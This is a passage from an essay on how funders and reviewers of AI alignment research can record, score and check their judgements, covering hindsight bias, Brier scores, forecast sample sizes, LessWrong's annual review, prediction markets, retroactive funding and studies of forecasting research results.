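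All of these methods may miss a consideration that has never occurred to anyone in the debate. For example, reviewers who are good at finding planted mistakes have only shown that they can find the kinds of mistake somebody thought to plant.

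## Recording a judgement so that it can be checked

Someone who judges a contribution using these checks may want to know, a few years later, how good their judgement was and whether to trust their next one. To find out, they need to know what they originally thought, and people remember this badly once they know what happened.

### What people remember after the result

In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave students a description of the events leading up to a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. Students who did not know how the war ended put the chance of a British victory at 34% on average, while those told that the British had won put it at 57%. Students told that the Gurkhas had won put the chance of a Gurkha victory at 38%, compared with 21% among those who did not know. Asking people to answer as if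 they had not heard the outcome did not remove the effect, which psychologists now call hindsight bias.

People also misremember their own forecasts. Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students how likely various events were, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao, and later asked them to recall their answers. For events they believed had happened, about three quarters of the students remembered giving higher probabilities than they had. A funder who in 2023 gave sparse autoencoders a 60% chance of practical success might likewise sincerely remember having always had doubts.

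Knowing the outcome also changes how people judge a decision. In 1988 Jonathan Baron and John Hershey described a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. An operation would raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His doctor decided to operate, which was a good decision on these figures because it gained the patient 3.8 years on average (0.92 × 5 − 0.08 × 10). People still rated the decision as worse when they read that the patient had died than when they read that he had lived, even though the participants Baron and Hershey asked said that outcomes should not affect such ratings. In 2023 Gilad Feldman and colleagues repeated the experiment with almost 700 people and found the same bias.

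Learning about a decision from its outcome is sometimes reasonable, because a bad result may reveal that the decision-maker ignored something. Readers in the experiment, though, already had all the relevant facts. Funders usually have only some of those facts.

Writing a forecast down protects against hindsight bias, because nobody has to remember what they predicted. It gives less protection against outcome bias, since a person can reread their old reasons and find them foolish only because the project failed. A funder could give the original proposal and reasons to someone who doesn't know the result and ask whether funding the project was sensible. This works only for projects obscure enough that the reviewer hasn't already heard how they turned out.

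### What to write down

A useful record includes the claim, the date it was made, a probability, what would settle the claim, and when it should be settled. Most early verdicts lack at least one of these. In 2016, for example, Open Philanthropy's advisors agreed that agent foundations was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. They named a condition and a period, but gave no probability and didn't specify what would count as helping.

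A forecast about the Jacobian lens could look like this, with a probability chosen only for illustration:

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The Jacobian lens, or a direct successor, helps auditors find a hidden goal |
| Date of the forecast | 5 December 2026 |
| Probability | 60% |
| What would settle it | A published audit in which eight teams look for a planted goal they know nothing about, four of them with the lens, and more of the teams with the lens find it |
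| Deadline | 31 December 2027 |
| If nobody runs such an audit | The forecast doesn't count |
| Main reason for doubt | Simpler tools may find a planted goal just as well |

The example forecast is clear enough to score, but it could easily come true by chance. If the lens made no difference and every team had an even chance of finding the goal, the teams with the lens would still do better 36% of the time. The audit would therefore show whether the forecast was correct, but not whether the lens works. Requiring a lead of at least three teams would fix most of this problem, because chance alone would produce such a lead only about 4% of the time. The forecaster would then have to lower the probability, since even a good lens might not produce a lead that large.

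When forecasts depend on someone running an experiment, the ones that get scored may not be a fair sample, because people who like a tool are more likely to test it and may choose a test that suits it. A separate forecast of whether anyone will run the experiment, and who, helps to check for this bias.

Recording which step the forecaster considers most doubtful also makes a later failure easier to interpret. Funders should keep the same records for proposals they reject, because otherwise they will only find out about mistakes among the proposals they funded. Anyone who changes their mind can add a new probability but should leave the old one in place.

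The easiest claims to settle are often the least important. "Another laboratory will publish a paper using this method by June" is easy to check, but someone could predict adoption well and still be bad at predicting whether the method makes AI safer. A forecaster should therefore make several forecasts about the same contribution, including some about whether it works under conditions its inventors did not choose. Forecasts about adoption should be scored separately.

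### Scoring the forecasts

The usual way to score probabilities is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability someone gave to an event, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a funder gives three projects chances of 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, and only the first succeeds. The score is

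(0.3² + 0.4² + 0.2²) / 3 = 0.29 / 3 ≈ 0.097

Someone who always says 0.5 scores 0.25, whatever happens.

Because the errors are squared, forecasters can expect the best (lowest) score by giving their real opinion. A forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance should expect a score of 0.21 if they say 0.7, because 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. They should expect 0.30 if they say 1 to look decisive, and saying 0.5 to be safe gives them 0.25.

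The funder's good score of 0.097 is partly luck. Even if the three probabilities were exactly right, the expected score would be about 0.20. The funder did better because the most likely project succeeded and the other two failed. If the second project had also succeeded, the score would have been 0.163.

Always saying 0.5 is also a weak standard in a field where most projects fail. If one agenda in ten succeeds, a person who gives every agenda a 10% chance will get an average Brier score of 0.09 without knowing anything about them, compared with 0.25 for always saying 0.5 (lower is better). A judge of alignment research should have to beat the score from always forecasting the usual success rate, if that rate is known.

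Brier scores are particularly bad at revealing errors in small probabilities. Mistaking a 2% chance of a large success for a 5% chance can direct funding to the wrong agenda, but it hardly affects the score. If the true chance is 2%, a forecaster who says 5% has an expected score of 0.0205, compared with 0.0196 for one who says 2%.

### How long a record has to be

Suppose one judge is right about 70% of yes-or-no questions and another about 60%. Someone wants a test that wrongly reports a difference only 5% of the time when there is none, and detects a real difference of this size 80% of the time. The number of settled questions that each judge needs is approximately

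n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.4) / (0.7 − 0.6)² ≈ 350

The 1.96 comes from the 5% and the 0.84 from the 80%. A judge who settles ten questions a year would need 35 years. Most people who judge alignment research have been doing it for far less time, and many of their questions overlap. Ten forecasts about sparse autoencoders may all turn out right or wrong for the same reason, so they are much weaker evidence than ten forecasts about unrelated projects.

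Larger differences in accuracy take fewer questions to detect. About 30 questions each are enough to tell a judge who is right 90% of the time from one who is right 60% of the time. Giving both judges the same questions can also reduce the number needed, because only the questions on which they disagree affect the comparison. If they disagree on a fifth of the questions, and the better judge is right on three quarters of those, about 155 questions are enough.

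A funder can use an adviser's record before it reaches statistical significance. If an adviser has been right on 21 of 30 questions, that result is about 1.9 times as likely if their true rate is 70% as it is if their true rate is 60%. A funder who began with even odds between the two rates should now put 66% on the higher one. This gives the funder reason to listen to the adviser slightly more, but little reason to ignore everyone else.

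Organisations can learn faster than individuals by pooling their forecasts. If twenty people at a foundation each have twenty forecasts resolved each year, the foundation gets 400 results. It still can't rank its staff, but within two years it could compare two ways of judging proposals, such as having reviewers discuss them before voting and having reviewers vote alone.

### A forum that reviews its old posts

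Some groups return to old judgements on a schedule. LessWrong, an online forum where many alignment researchers publish, has held an annual review since 2019. At the end of each year its users look back at the posts of the previous calendar year, which are by then between one and two years old. The process takes about two months:

1. For two weeks, users nominate posts by casting preliminary votes. A post needs two positive votes to continue.
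2. For four weeks, users write reviews that explain how a post has helped them, what it got wrong or what they have learned since. A post needs at least one review to reach the final.
3. For two weeks, users vote on the posts that remain.

Strong votes use disproportionately more points than weak ones. *Are we full of bullshit?*, which announced the review of 2024's posts, explains that a vote of strength 1 uses 1 point, strength 4 uses 10 and strength 9 uses 45. With a budget of 500 points, a user can cast eleven votes of strength 9 or fifty of strength 4. This discourages people from giving a very strong vote to everything they like.

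| | Posts from 2023 | Posts from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Written | 6,264 | 4,826 |
| Nominated | 662 | 671 |
| Reviewed, with a positive vote total | 209 | 196 |
| Chosen as the best of the year | 50 | 50 |
| People who wrote reviews | 100 | 94 |

The figures come from *Voting Results for the 2023 Review* and *voting results for the 2024 review*. About 1% of the posts from 2024 made the final list. Of the 363 people who voted that year, 135 cast six or more votes, so a fairly small group did most of the comparing.

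According to the announcement, neither proofs nor experiments can settle most of the forum's questions, so its members need a way to revisit posts that once excited them and check whether the ideas still make sense.

Commenters doubted that this process would catch bad ideas. One pointed out that it searches for the best posts without really trying to disprove popular ones, and proposed an opposite contest for posts that readers loved but that turned out to be false or badly confused. Another replied that anyone can compare the most popular posts with the review's results to see which have dropped out. This comparison is useful, but it doesn't show whether a post dropped out because somebody found a mistake or because nobody felt like reviewing it.

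Because a post needs a review to reach the final, a critical review of an unreviewed post may help it advance. This can discourage people from reviewing posts they think are bad. Critics still have some reason to write, since the forum displays well-received objections beside the winning posts. For example, people who look up a winning post on AI control also see a prominent argument against it.

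The review's later verdict is doubtful, for reasons that apply to peer esteem generally. The voters mostly belong to the community that first praised the posts, and votes from users with high standing on the forum count for more. After a delay of one or two years, some excitement will have faded, but the consequences may not have appeared yet. Wang and colleagues found that highly novel papers tend to need longer than that.

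The review of 2023's posts shows how a retrospective judgement can also follow current fashion. One reviewer, looking back at their own well-known critique of interpretability, wrote that they had become more optimistic about the field, mainly because of sparse autoencoders. Another called sparse autoencoders one of the field's most important recent developments. Voting ended in early February 2025, and in March Google DeepMind published its disappointing results from using them to detect harmful intent. Both reviewers may have been reasonable given what they knew, but their verdicts would have looked different two months later.

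The written reviews are more useful than the ranking. The forum asks reviewers to give details, such as which plans a post changed, rather than just call it great or overrated. A reader can check a claim that a post led a team to drop a method, whereas a high vote total only shows that people still liked the post.

### Betting on opinion, and grading it by machine

Before the vote, users can bet play money on the website Manifold on whether a post will be among the review's top fifty, and the prices serve as a forecast. In early December 2026 the price implied a 45% chance for Google DeepMind's 2025 statement on interpretability, which had 151 points from readers' votes. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025) had 416 points but a 25% chance, and *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) had 339 points and a 29% chance.

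If many informed people had traded, these prices would suggest that immediate popularity is a poor guide to the review. But such markets can have very little trading. In April 2025, the market *Will "Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024" make the top fifty* appears to have had one trader and ten units of play money. It had opened at 14% and stood at 24%, so one person's small bet may have produced the entire change. Anyone using a price as evidence should first check how many people have traded and how large a bet it would take to move the price.

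Even with many traders, the market would only predict how people will vote. A trader who thinks a post is wrong but knows the voters love it should still bet on it. The bet over Open Philanthropy's next verdict on MIRI also rewards predicting an opinion.

Language models make it easy to review far more old material than people could. *Hall of Fame* ranks people who commented on the technology site Hacker News in December 2015, using grades that a language model gave their comments with ten years of hindsight. The top-ranked commenter averaged 3.83 over 25 grades, but the third had only 5 grades and the sixth only 3, so chance could easily have decided much of the order.

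Many of the grades also reward something other than foresight. Some comments received a high grade for correctly explaining how a technology already worked, and one received a B with the note that it was "more summary than prediction". The commenters had not written down probabilities either, so the model had to interpret what each of them meant after the outcomes were known. Fischhoff's students went wrong in the same situation.

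Someone grading old alignment posts could avoid part of this problem by splitting the work. One person or model would extract the predictions and estimate how confident each author sounded, without seeing any later information. Another would then check what happened. This would still favour authors who wrote about things that are easy to check.

### Funders who look back, and funders who wait

Grantmakers sometimes review their own choices. In 2015 Open Philanthropy gave $1,186,000 to a programme run by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies. The programme funded 37 projects on AI safety, about eight of which had been below the bar for funding when Open Philanthropy decided to contribute. About a year and a half later, Open Philanthropy judged from these projects' first-year reports that six had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than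 expected.

This is useful information about marginal grants, and funders rarely publish it. But the evidence came from the researchers' own reports, and the review gives no earlier probabilities to compare the result with. Open Philanthropy also said it had little confidence in many of its judgements, because it had not examined the projects in depth.

One part of the review shows how easily a second early judgement can be mistaken for one made after the research was done. Amodei, who was on the programme's selection panel, had argued for 11 proposals to reach the second round. Ten did, and four of those received grants. Open Philanthropy took this as a sign that Amodei's presence had probably been beneficial. The panel's decision shows that other reviewers came to like the four proposals, but it doesn't show that the research was any good.

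The review did make Open Philanthropy more worried about researchers who describe their existing work as AI safety without trying to find or solve any of the field's open problems. A funder with that worry can make a forecast when it awards its next grant, for example about whether the team will publish any work it would not have done without the grant.

A funder can also delay the judgement and pay only for work that has already succeeded. This is called retroactive funding, and its supporters argue that people can agree more easily on what was useful than on what will be. In 2021 Optimism, a project that builds software for the cryptocurrency Ethereum, paid about $1 million to 58 projects that had already helped Ethereum's users and developers.

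Researchers need money before they have results, so retroactive funding usually needs investors. An impact certificate is a sellable claim to the credit for a project. Suppose a foundation promises to pay $100,000 for a safety tool's certificate if auditors find the tool useful within three years. Ignoring interest, an investor who thinks this has a 30% chance of happening could pay the researchers up to $30,000 for the certificate now without expecting to lose money. The investor has a financial reason to judge the research accurately. Paul Christiano and Katja Grace tried buying such certificates with small sums in 2015.

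The arrangement can encourage harmful projects. Suppose a project has a 20% chance of doing good worth 10 and an 80% chance of doing harm worth 5. On average it does harm worth 2. It may still attract investors, because they get a share of the reward if it goes well and pay nothing extra if it goes badly. Owen Cotton-Barratt and a co-author raised this danger in 2022. The danger is serious in AI safety, where research meant to make models safer can also make them more capable. The buyer could promise to pay no more than the project was worth when it began, including its risks, but then somebody still has to make the difficult early judgement.

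Waiting to reward research does not help either if the funder still has no sound standard for judging it. A foundation that rewarded past interpretability research at the start of 2025 might have paid generously for work on sparse autoencoders, but much less a year later. Retroactive funding best suits contributions whose value a test can establish, such as a tool that can be tested on planted flaws. For a new theory of agency, the payment would probably depend on what the foundation's advisers favored that year.

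### Predicting how research will turn out

If people can predict the results of experiments, a funder can learn something about a project before paying for it, and can test advisers on questions that will be answered soon. Psychologists and economists have tried predicting the results of replications, in which researchers repeat a published study to see whether its finding holds up. By 2021, several projects had let researchers bet on a total of 103 findings, and the markets gave the correct outcome a probability above 50% for 73% of them. Replication is a fairly sound way to check these predictions because it relies on new data rather than a vote, although a replication can also go wrong.

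Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope asked 208 academic experts to predict how hard people would work at a simple online task under 15 different incentives. Experts with more citations or a higher academic rank were no more accurate than the others. But the average of all the forecasts was more accurate than about 96% of the individual ones. A funder who can't tell which adviser is best may therefore get a better forecast by collecting their probabilities separately and taking the average.

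In 2024 Xiaoliang Luo and colleagues ran a similar test with language models and human experts, showing them pairs of neuroscience abstracts. One abstract in each pair was real, and the other had altered results. The models chose the real one 81% of the time and the experts 63%. This tests the ability to recognise plausible results, and it counts the reported result as correct even if the paper was wrong.

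A 2025 study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues is closer to a funder's problem. They took pairs of competing ideas from AI papers and asked which would score better on a set of benchmarks. On ideas about language processing, a model they had trained for the task was right 64% of the time and human experts 49%. On the full set of pairs, their model was right 77% of the time, while models without this extra training did no better than guessing. All the papers in the test were newer than the model's original training data, so that data was unlikely to contain the answers. Models have improved greatly since then, so today's could probably do better.

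A model that learns which ideas raise scores could help researchers avoid wasted experiments, but it could also steer money away from work meant to find what current benchmarks miss.

Chenglei Si and colleagues tested early judgements more directly by having people rate the same ideas before and after somebody carried them out. In an earlier study, researchers in language processing had rated ideas from a language model as more novel than ideas from human experts. For the 2025 study, Si and colleagues recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each one an idea from either a human expert or a language model. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours on the idea and wrote a short paper. Other researchers then reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas had come from.

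Scores for novelty, excitement, expected effectiveness and overall quality fell significantly more for the machine's ideas than for the human ideas. The machine's ideas lost their earlier lead, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures. Reviewers who had read only the proposals had evidently been impressed by something that the experiments did not confirm. Human applicants can also learn to write proposals that sound better than the research turns out to be.

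The second set of ratings still comes from peer review, which is inconsistent, and 100 hours may be too short for an ambitious idea. But the second reviewers could see results, so a shift in fashion doesn't fully explain the change in scores. A funder could copy the design cheaply by rating a batch of proposals, paying for a month of work on each, and having new reviewers rate the results. If one kind of proposal consistently loses more points than the others, the funder has found a bias it can correct for in the next round, well before anyone knows which projects mattered.
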